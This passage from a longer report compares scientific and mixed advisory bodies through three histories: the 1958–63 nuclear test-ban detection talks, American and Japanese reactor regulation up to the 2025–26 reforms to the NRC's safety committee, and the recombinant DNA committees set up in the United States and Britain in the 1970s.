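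A second discovery was potentially more damaging. Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, had asked scientists to look for ways to cheat, and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out that a large enough underground cavity would muffle an explosion. In ordinary rock, the blast crushes its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, which would weaken the signal. According to Barth, the theory predicted a reduction of up to 300 times, so a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like a 1-kiloton one.

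Bethe had told the 1958 conference that such muffling would not work. He supported a test ban, but he accepted Latter's theory and helped present it to the Soviet scientists, although he felt "deeply embarrassed" to suggest that they might cheat on such a scale. His conduct is good evidence that scientists can accept an argument that goes against their political hopes. But the theory did not cover whether a country could dig so large a hole in secret, and the United States did not set off its first explosion to test the theory until the day before the next scientific meeting ended.

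### One set of data, two formulas

Technical Working Group 2 brought American, Soviet and British scientists together in Geneva in November and December 1959. The day before it began, Secretary of State Christian Herter said that the United States would find it hard to accept a complete ban if its scientists thought the detection instruments were inadequate. The scientists therefore knew that a pessimistic finding could prevent a complete ban. Jacobson and Stein inferred that the Soviet scientists had instructions to accept nothing that made detection look harder than it had in 1958.

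The group argued first about seismographs. The Soviet scientists claimed that the Americans had recorded the new tests on instruments that did not match the 1958 specifications. In the second week the two sides discovered that the English and Russian texts of those specifications differed. The only American fluent in Russian had left the 1958 conference before the final drafting. The Americans built an instrument to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake struck within eight hours, and the Soviet version was considerably worse at picking up the first movement. The Soviet scientists still did not withdraw their objection.

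The scientists also disagreed about which measurements to count. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out two Californian stations with unusually low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he thought readings were unreliable. The Americans wanted to use all the data, and their statistician, John Tukey, accused him of distorting the numbers. These choices led to two formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

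American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 under the American formula and 4.2 under the Soviet one, a gap of 0.55. At 10 kilotons the magnitudes are 4.65 and about 4.87, a gap of 0.22, and at about 45 kilotons the formulas agree. The dispute was therefore mostly about small explosions, which were the hardest to police.

To turn the gap into a number of earthquakes, the scientists needed to know how many occur each year above each magnitude. A common rule of thumb is that the number rises about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a drop of 0.55 gives about 3.5 times as many. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7,000, close to the first Soviet estimate of 7,400, but the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. The formulas alone do not explain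 that reduction, which probably reflects other disagreements, such as which of three magnitude scales to use. The 1958 conference had agreed on an estimate of 10,000, so each side had moved away from it in the direction that suited its government.

Neither figure was very reliable. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American team, told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Applying them to the rest of the world introduced more uncertainty than the new tests had, and Panofsky thought Americans had probably made too much of the issue. Many of the American scientists came to agree with the Soviet view that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

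Barth found that every American and Soviet scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans held quite different views about a test ban. Their government had not told them to disagree with the Soviet side, and Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists were insincere. The British team accepted most of the American conclusions but not those on magnitude and the number of earthquakes. This suggests that the American figure was open to honest doubt, although the British government was also keener on a ban. The group could agree only on some improvements to equipment, and it returned the other issues to the diplomats.

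### The treaty that left out underground tests

The talks continued without success until January 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States and the Soviet Union tried harder to reach an agreement. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country would monitor the others with its own equipment, so the treaty needed no international control posts or inspectors. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. According to Ringdal (1987), the treaty did not significantly reduce the number of tests, but its signatories moved theirs underground.

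By 1963 the technical dispute mattered less, because American officials believed that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions as well as they had expected in 1958 that stations inside it would. Jacobson and Stein concluded that the 1958 scientists had probably done as well as the evidence allowed.

### Twenty years inside a diplomatic forum

The next body of experts had much more time. In July 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva, a standing forum of governments, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. According to Console, in *The GSE Story*, Sweden had helped prepare for this in March with a paper on how countries could jointly monitor a complete test ban. Governments appointed the group's members, but their research did not have to depend on how political negotiations were going.

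In March 1978 the group recommended a global monitoring system (Husebye and Ringdal, 1978). It then tested its ideas in three international trials, the first in 1984 and the last starting in January 1995. By contrast, the control post that the experts specified in 1958 had no working prototype until 1960. In late 1995 the group met to recommend the auxiliary seismic stations for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which governments concluded in 1996. Seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, and Ringdal (1996) gave the group much of the credit. He was partly judging his own work, since he had been the group's scientific secretary throughout, but the network did go ahead. In *The CTBT*, Dahlman (2006), a former chairman of the group, reported more than 300 monitoring stations of all kinds in about 90 countries.

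The group consisted of technical experts, so it was not a mixed body. Its advantages over the 1958 conference were that it lasted longer, worked within a forum where diplomats made the political decisions, and had far more underground tests to study. Even so, governments took 18 years after its first report to reach a treaty, and in 2006 Dahlman thought the treaty was still a long way from entering into force.

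### Would a better arrangement have helped?

Jacobson and Stein thought the American government had combined its experts badly. They wanted leaders to hear scientists with opposing views debate, because a single adviser's hopes can bias an estimate without anyone noticing. They also wanted a wider range of sciences, noting that neither Bethe's study panel nor the president's science committee had included a seismologist. They thought diplomats needed to learn enough science to question what they heard, and more agencies needed scientists of their own. They approved of scientists advising negotiators but were warier of having them negotiate. When scientists did negotiate, they did better with a narrow task, as in mid-1959, when an earlier working group agreed on ways to detect explosions in space and offered alternative systems instead of a single one.

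The Kennedy administration adopted much of this from 1961. It created an arms control agency with its own scientific advisers, and its chief negotiator studied the technical issues closely. In 1962 American scientists went to Geneva to brief delegates from neutral countries, and the Swedish delegate soon said that Swedish experts saw no marked difference between their views and the American ones. But the Soviet government now rejected any international control system, and the complete ban failed again. Jacobson and Stein doubted that the US Senate would have ratified a complete ban. They concluded that whether governments would accept controls was a political question that science could not settle.

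A mixed delegation in 1958 might still have avoided some of the trouble. Someone responsible for policy could have insisted on a threshold before the talks began, or refused to tie the negotiations to one network based on one test. The delegation might also have asked whether to leave underground tests for later. Senator Albert Gore proposed this in November 1958, because the United States could police a ban on atmospheric tests with its own instruments. The US government did not seriously propose such a treaty until August 1962, so nobody knows whether Khrushchev would have signed one earlier.

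## Nuclear reactors: one agency to promote and regulate

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw civil nuclear power in the United States, had far more resources than the scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 with data from a single underground test and no clear instructions. It ran laboratories with thousands of staff, and a committee of reactor specialists examined every application to build a power station. Its difficulty was that it had to make the nuclear industry grow as well as keep it safe.

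### Three jobs for one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology, until then a government monopoly, to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its weapons work and gained two new duties, to encourage companies to build reactors and to protect the public from reactor hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the present regulator, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these functions proved incompatible within a single agency.

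In 1954, Congress and President Eisenhower's officials wanted nuclear power mostly to stay ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union and to show that the atom had peaceful uses, since nobody urgently needed the electricity. In 1956 Congress narrowly defeated a bill that would have made the Atomic Energy Commission build six pilot plants itself, so the agency was under pressure to show that private companies were making progress.

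AEC officials took accidents seriously, not least because a bad one could destroy the industry, but they also feared that strict rules would put investors off. They gave a company a construction permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, and decided on an operating licence once the plant was complete. Building could therefore begin while some safety questions were still open, and the company had spent most of the money by the time officials decided on the licence.

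### What the safeguards committee could do

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards consisted of part-time consultants, each an authority on some aspect of reactor technology. It was separate from the AEC's weapons advisers. Its members reviewed each application independently of the AEC's staff, but the AEC's five commissioners made the decision.

In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee reported that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC's staff were more optimistic, and on 2 August the commissioners granted a permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony.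 Congress learned of the committee's doubts only because the dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed them. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the committee's report.

The reactor was eventually built. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. Congress had already strengthened the committee in 1957 by giving it a basis in law, ordering the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licensing cases, and requiring a public hearing for every reactor. Congressional staff also considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted it could recruit good people.

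Publicity gave the committee more influence, but it still had no veto and no control over research money. In 1966 it warned that the latest reactors were so large that a molten core might burn through the concrete floor of the containment building. An AEC task force agreed the next year that containment might fail. Public safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested. The committee pressed for research, but the AEC moved money from safety work on existing designs to the breeder programme.

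### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, emergency pumps would have to flood the core again within about a minute. Designers relied on computer programs to show that this would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho checked the programs against an electrically heated model core that was 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real one. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that a real system would fail, but nobody had predicted the result.

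The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, and in June 1971 it issued interim safety standards that allowed licensing to continue. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) two years earlier, publicised the tests in July. Its leading figures on the issue were Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who later admitted that at the time he did not know the basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

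They learned quickly, largely from the AEC's own scientists. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account written soon after the hearings, describes their visit to the Oak Ridge laboratory that November. The interim standards were based on the assumption that the core would keep its shape as it heated up. But in Oak Ridge experiments that the AEC had stopped funding in June, fuel rods had swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak temperature. Kendall calculated that about 85 per cent of the rods could swell enough to block most of the channel around them. A senior Oak Ridge manager told AEC headquarters that Kendall was using the data properly.

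After a licensing board for a reactor near New York questioned the standards, the AEC called national hearings. They began in January 1972, took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) pointed out that AEC employees made up the hearing board. The critics could cross-examine witnesses but could not compel anyone to appear. The AEC kept the safeguards committee out of the hearings and refused to release its review of the standards. It released most of the other documents only when the critics threatened to sue.

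The documents and witnesses revealed how many of the AEC's own experts had doubts:

- Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed such systems, and his deputy had rejected the whole logic of the standards four weeks before the AEC issued them. They thought that nobody could yet predict how the systems would perform well enough to license reactors.
- The chairman of the task force that wrote the standards conceded that a member who wanted more caution understood the disputed point better than he did.
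- P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had cancelled, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns.
- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that headquarters had inhibited open discussion of safety in his laboratory's reports.

Rosen had already lost his post, and Haire later lost his, though the AEC denied punishing Haire for his testimony. Alvin Weinberg, who published his argument about trans-scientific questions that same year, was then director of Oak Ridge. He complained to the AEC's chairman that the laboratories should have helped write the standards from the start.

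Kendall readily agreed that the laboratory scientists knew more than he did, but he told the board that "they are not heard". He and Ford contributed independence more than consequence expertise, since most of their case rested on reactor physics and engineering. The hearings are therefore good evidence for letting outsiders see documents and question officials without fear for their jobs, but weaker evidence for putting doctors or ecologists on a reactor committee.

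The challenge had a modest effect on the rules. In autumn 1972, while the hearings continued, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with licensing 17 new plants. Its final rule of December 1973 made what Walker and Wellock call "small but important revisions". But a new AEC chairman, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Milton Shaw, the official who had cut it back.

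### A separate regulator

The hearings strengthened the case for breaking up the AEC. Critics wanted a stricter regulator, while President Nixon, facing the energy crisis of 1973–74, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. In 1974 Congress gave the AEC's promotional work to a new energy research agency and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

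The NRC no longer had to promote the industry, but it went on licensing reactors freely. Peter Bradford, who was an NRC commissioner in March 1979, testified in *U.S. Senate Hearing on "Three Mile Island"* (Bradford, 2009) that the American licensing process had by that month issued more licences than the next five countries combined. A large study commissioned by the AEC and published in 1975 concluded that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Reviewers inside and outside the NRC criticised it, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

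### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

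The NRC and the industry had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely begin with a large broken pipe, and the critics in the cooling hearings had concentrated on the same accident. Kendall and Ford had been right to question the computer programs, but reactor physics gave them little reason to ask how tired operators would respond to a confusing control panel.

President Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. Its 12 members included the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, the sociologist Cora Marrett, Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, the steelworkers' leader Lloyd McBride, and Anne Trunk, who lived near the plant. They reported in October 1979 that the main problems lay with people rather than equipment, but they refused to put all the blame on the operators.

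The Kemeny Commission found that nobody had prepared the crew for an accident like this one. In an account published by MIT Technology Review, Kemeny recalled asking a manufacturer's head of training about his biggest improvement, which was to ban engineers from teaching operators because operators could not understand them. Operators therefore no longer learned from the people who knew why the reactor behaved as it did. The commission also learned that a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and that operators there had also cut the flow of emergency cooling water. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues that this could uncover a reactor core, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island. The commission also blamed a widespread attitude in the industry and the NRC, where people had come to treat reactor safety as a settled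 fact after years without a public casualty.

After the accident, a mixed body could see all this, but so could other kinds of investigators. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office, compared eight investigations and found that most agreed on the causes, including poor training and procedures. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. Nobody can say whether a sociologist or a union leader on the safeguards committee would have made the NRC take them seriously in 1977.

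The NRC adopted much of what the inquiry wanted. It toughened operator training and testing, reviewed control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and opened an office to study mishaps across the industry. It also required utilities to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles. Carter rejected the most radical proposal, to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single head, and instead gave their chairman more power. The inquiry's members did not go as far as recommending a moratorium on new plants. They agreed unanimously that fundamental change was needed, but six of the twelve also made a joint supplementary statement, which appears in the record of their hearing before the U.S. Congress.

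### The industry's own inspectors

The inquiry had also urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards. In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, spend weeks at a plant and then grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives of the other companies, who have a reason to care because an accident at one plant could lead to the others being shut down. Insurers also take the grades into account.

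The industry's performance improved greatly. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. INPO's president told another presidential inquiry in 2010 that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that such shutdowns had since become rare. Output measures safety only indirectly, but a plant that seldom breaks down puts less strain on its safety systems and crew.

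If INPO deserves the credit, technical experts policing one another may have achieved more than any mixed body. However, INPO relied partly on the government's power. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987, having discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty. Output also rose much more in the 1990s than in the 1980s, which weakens the case for crediting either INPO or the Kemeny Commission. By then, competition in electricity markets had given owners another reason to run plants well. According to a *Book Review* on the website LessWrong, Tom Wellock's later history, *Safe Enough?*, shows that safety gradually improved largely because engineers learned to quantify risk better.

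Even as a separate regulator, the NRC did not always enforce its own decisions. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. The NRC had classified some of the underlying problems as resolved as early as 1978.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

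Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent ten-person inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor. Like Kemeny's, it was a mixed body whose members included a seismologist, a former reactor engineer, lawyers, a chemist and the head of the chamber of commerce in Okuma, one of the two towns where the plant stood. In July 2012 the members called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and described the regulators as captives of the power companies. Both the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power. Years earlier, regulators had decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, and had asked the companies to write the justification.

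After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for explosions or fires that might disable much of their equipment. Japanese regulators learned of these measures but did not tell TEPCO about them. The inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

As in the AEC's case, the experts already had the vital information, and their institutions gave them reasons not to act on it. Capture is only part of the explanation, though. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, but it survived because another company had built it on higher ground. American reactors have never faced a comparable wave, so we can't tell how much the NRC's independence contributed to their better record since 1979. Japan created a new regulator outside the economy ministry in September 2012.

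### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In the United States, critics of the NRC increasingly complained about delay. The owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received an operating licence in 1960. The owners of Seabrook, in New Hampshire, applied in 1973 and did not receive an operating licence until 1990. Seabrook cost more than 20 times as much per unit of capacity as Yankee Rowe, or roughly five times as much after inflation, although its larger safety systems and long political battles account for some of the difference. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make licensing more efficient.

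On 23 May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reorganise, cut staff and rewrite its regulations. The State of Oklahoma's summary, *Executive Order 14300*, calls the new deadlines the heart of the order: 18 months to decide on a new reactor of any type, and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The order (White House, 2025) also required the NRC to reduce the safeguards committee to "the minimum necessary" under the law, and to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

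On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule to carry this out. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the committee has nine members and may in future have as few as seven. The NRC will no longer have to send it applications to renew licences. The committee also loses its three-yearly review of safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. Its reviews do not cover emergency planning outside the plant.

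Supporters argue that specialists' time is scarce. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the change focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also welcomed the change. There is evidence that the NRC can work faster. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement* (2026), Senator Shelley Moore Capito said that the NRC had recently renewed one reactor's licence in nearly half the time and cost that were normal two years earlier. Leaving emergency planning to others is also defensible, since reactor specialists have no particular knowledge of how to evacuate a town.

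The committee's history makes the limit to novel issues harder to defend. Its most important warning, in 1966, concerned larger versions of a familiar design, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with an ordinary valve. The NRC may still ask for a review of such matters, but it would have to recognise the problem first. The NRC also expects to save only about $390,000 a year, whereas its proposed budget for 2027 is nearly $80 million below the previous one. Commissioner Bradley Crowell has a wider worry about the cuts, which EIN Presswire also reported. He told senators that the NRC had met its faster timetables while reviewing applications roughly one at a time, and that it might lack the skills to assess several new designs at once.

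The order has also revived the question of what the NRC is for. The agency's revised mission statement includes enabling nuclear energy. Nieh says the agency remains independent and committed to safety, but at a conference in March 2026 he defined success as "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The AEC's leaders measured their progress in much the same way in 1956. But the NRC is still a separate agency, and unlike the AEC it doesn't build or fund reactors.

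The rule on the safeguards committee takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would write the order's instructions on the committee into law, and the bill is pending in the Senate.

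## Recombinant DNA: the American and British committees compared

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to police work it was also promoting. In the 1970s the NIH, the US government's main funder of medical research, wrote the safety rules for the new recombinant DNA experiments of the biologists it paid. Britain faced the same technology and the same alarm at the same time. At first nearly everyone on the American committee was a scientist, whereas trade unionists, managers and people chosen to represent the public held ten of the nineteen seats on the British one. Few episodes come as close to a natural experiment (a comparison that nobody designed) on mixed bodies.

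### The biologists' alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could cut DNA at particular points with enzymes that left "sticky" ends, which would attach to any other piece cut the same way. They could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which would copy the gene as it multiplied. They usually used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut. Biologists worried about giving it genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, because bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might then spread disease. These hazards were conjectural, since nobody had seen this happen.

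In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* with four recommendations (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked scientists to think carefully before inserting any other animal DNA into bacteria. They wanted NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting of scientists to discuss what to do next. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans, who already had interesting results, were trying to keep others out of the field.

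The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, nearly a third of them from outside the United States. They voted to replace the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

The organisers limited the discussion to accidents. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) reports that Berg's group had dropped a paragraph on deliberate misuse from a draft of its letter. Russell studied the response in about thirty-two countries and found that none of the people who developed the safety procedures, including the British, had seriously considered biological weapons. The British committee's broad membership was therefore not enough to put deliberate misuse on its agenda.

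### A committee of insiders

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, first met the day after Asilomar ended. In July 1975, with only eight of its twelve members present, it weakened a subcommittee's draft rules. It received many letters of protest. About fifty scientists signed one that asked for stricter rules and for new members who understood epidemics and plant diseases and did not use the technique themselves. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that four members of the subcommittee were developing recombinant DNA methods.

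In December the committee compared three drafts paragraph by paragraph, spending at most ten minutes on each paragraph at the first reading, and produced rules stricter than Asilomar's. Russell gives two main reasons: a laboratory had just produced weakened bacteria, which made strict rules easier to work under, and three of the Asilomar organisers came to argue for caution. Members also feared that Congress would step in if they failed. So a committee of scientists did correct itself, but only after protests from other scientists and under political scrutiny.

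The guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976 combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with open benches, to P4, a sealed unit with filtered or sterilised exhaust air and tightly controlled entry. Biological containment relied on bacteria that would not survive outside the laboratory. At the first level, EK1, scientists used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2 they had to show in laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million of the altered bacteria would pass on its genetic marker outside special laboratory conditions, and at EK3 they had to confirm this in animals. One reason for requiring physical barriers as well is that a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so even under the EK2 standard about 10,000 could pass on the marker if the whole litre escaped.

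The required level depended largely on how closely the donor of the DNA was related to humans. DNA from adult frog tissue, for instance, needed P2 with EK2, while DNA from adult monkey tissue needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as those with genes for botulinum toxin. They applied only to NIH-funded research, although other federal agencies soon adopted them, and companies could choose whether to follow them.

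NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had insisted on a public hearing before he approved the rules. He held it in February 1976 before a different body, his own general advisory committee, which included social scientists and others from outside biology. Robert Sinsheimer, a leading biologist on that committee, feared that altered organisms could not be recalled once they escaped, because they reproduce. He wanted all the work done at one national site under the highest precautions. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote to ask for a two-year halt, and thought NIH was the wrong institution to judge the ethics. Fredrickson sent the RAC a summary of the comments. In April the RAC rejected most of the suggested changes and did not discuss the broader objections.

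This is fairly good evidence for putting different kinds of people on the same committee. Fredrickson had two committees with a wide range of knowledge between them, but as Russell points out, they advised him separately and had little chance to learn from each other. The RAC may also have been less cautious than biologists in general. In early 1977 a reporter for the *Boston Globe* polled about 1,250 senior biologists. Of the 490 who replied, 39 per cent wanted stricter guidelines and 44 per cent thought the existing ones were strong enough, but worried biologists may have been more likely to reply.

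### The city of Cambridge steps in

Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted without waiting for the federal government. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for moderate-containment experiments, and some of its biologists objected. In July 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, announced a three-month moratorium on the riskier work. The City Council then created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, which answered to the city rather than to the agency that funded the research.

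After four months, having heard scientists from both sides, the board decided that the research could go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories had to write a manual of procedures, check the purity of the organisms they used and monitor their workers' health more closely, and the City Council had to approve each institution's biohazard committee. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules also put laboratory technicians on those committees alongside the scientists and required safety training for everyone who did the work.

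Most of these additions concerned how people would behave in the laboratory, which the RAC had left largely to the scientist in charge. Technicians are well placed to know whether their colleagues follow the rules. Nobody has shown that the extra conditions prevented an illness, but they addressed a gap in the federal scheme without stopping the research. They also made scientists afraid that every city would write its own rules.

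### Adding the public in 1978

The guidelines needed revision within six months but contained no procedure for it. Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that work on a new version began in January 1977 and took two years. Meanwhile members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and opponents brought two lawsuits.

Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, finally approved the revision on condition that the RAC change too. On 29 December 1978 the committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The secretary would now appoint members instead of NIH's director, and the committee would discuss technical questions and policy together. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became chairman.

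Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine. Little in the enlarged committee's record supports this fear. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the physical containment rules for many experiments with the standard strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining supervision to local institutions. But by then scientists agreed much more about the hazards, so the lay members had an easier task than they would have had in 1975.

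Sources disagree about whether NIH meant to include the public from the beginning. The Institute of Medicine, then the health branch of the National Academies, wrote in *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) that Fredrickson originally proposed that a third of the members be non-scientists, such as ethicists, theologians and university presidents. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, because NIH set up the committee on 7 October 1974, according to its page *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, and Fredrickson did not become director until 1975. Russell describes an all-scientist group at the first meeting, which later asked for a non-scientist and got a professor of government. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, called its first version "predominantly scientific" in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The Institute of Medicine may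 have confused the original plan with the 1978 reform.

### Britain seats the unions

Britain's government also began with expert working parties. The second, which published the Williams Report in 1976, recommended a permanent committee that would "command the respect of the public as well as of the scientific community". This became the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Besides its chairman, the physician Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, it had eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists to represent laboratory workers, four members to represent the public interest and two from management. Shirley Williams, the education secretary, had noticed that so few British scientists did this kind of work that if too many of them joined the committee, they would in effect regulate themselves.

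GMAG assessed scientists' proposals individually instead of publishing a long list of experiments and the precautions for each. It considered the experiment, the laboratory and the experience of the staff, then assigned the proposal to one of four containment categories. It had received 102 proposals by mid-February 1978. Its advice was not legally binding, but from August 1978 anyone planning such work, including a company, had to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, whose inspectors could take offenders to court.

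Technical expertise mattered in drafting this law. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the inspectors, first defined genetic manipulation as any activity likely to alter the genes of any organism. Critics pointed out that this definition could cover making yoghurt, spraying roses and having children. The commission got a workable definition only after it asked GMAG for one.

The government chose the public-interest members without publishing any criteria. After two years it asked one of them, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, to stand down, although he wanted to stay and two of the other three were keen to leave. Ravetz had been active and sometimes critical. Officials said they wanted balance and continuity, but they replaced three of the four public members at once, which reduced continuity. A lay member who depends on the government for reappointment may find it harder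 to be critical.

The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, another British committee, shows what GMAG's designers were trying to avoid. It consisted of a few specialists, with no union or public members. In 1976 its inspector visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University and overlooked its lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities, because its head, Henry Bedson, had a reputation as a careful virologist. In 1978 a photographer at the university caught smallpox and died, and Bedson killed himself. A union published the confidential report on the outbreak, which criticised the inspection, and the government later added union members to the group. Someone with no training in virology could have noticed the missing shower. But inspectors from the World Health Organization had also criticised the laboratory's safety and still let the work continue until a deadline, so noticing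 the faults might not have been enough.

### Trade secrets

GMAG's broad membership caused trouble as soon as companies had to tell it their plans. The companies feared that showing a proposal to the group might prevent them from patenting the result later, and that its union and management members might have links with rival firms. The union members refused to accept any secrecy that might stop them from warning the workers they represented.

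On 16 December 1977 the group agreed to try a compromise for six months, which Williams explained to Parliament (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1978). If the chairman accepted that a proposal was commercially sensitive, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality would see it. An MP had asked why the chairman had "banned" the unions' representatives. Williams reported that three of the four representatives had signed by 16 February and joined the discussion of the sensitive proposals that day (Hansard, *Genetic Manipulation*).

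A parliamentary committee still complained that GMAG now had "apparently first and second class members". Russell defends the scheme because it affected few proposals and the American rules did not bind companies. He also suspects that union members would rarely have examined the technical details, but thinks they could at least assure workers that somebody had. If he is right, the unions did more to make the group trustworthy than to help it find hazards, which was useful but isn't evidence that mixed bodies notice more risks.

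### Scoring the risk

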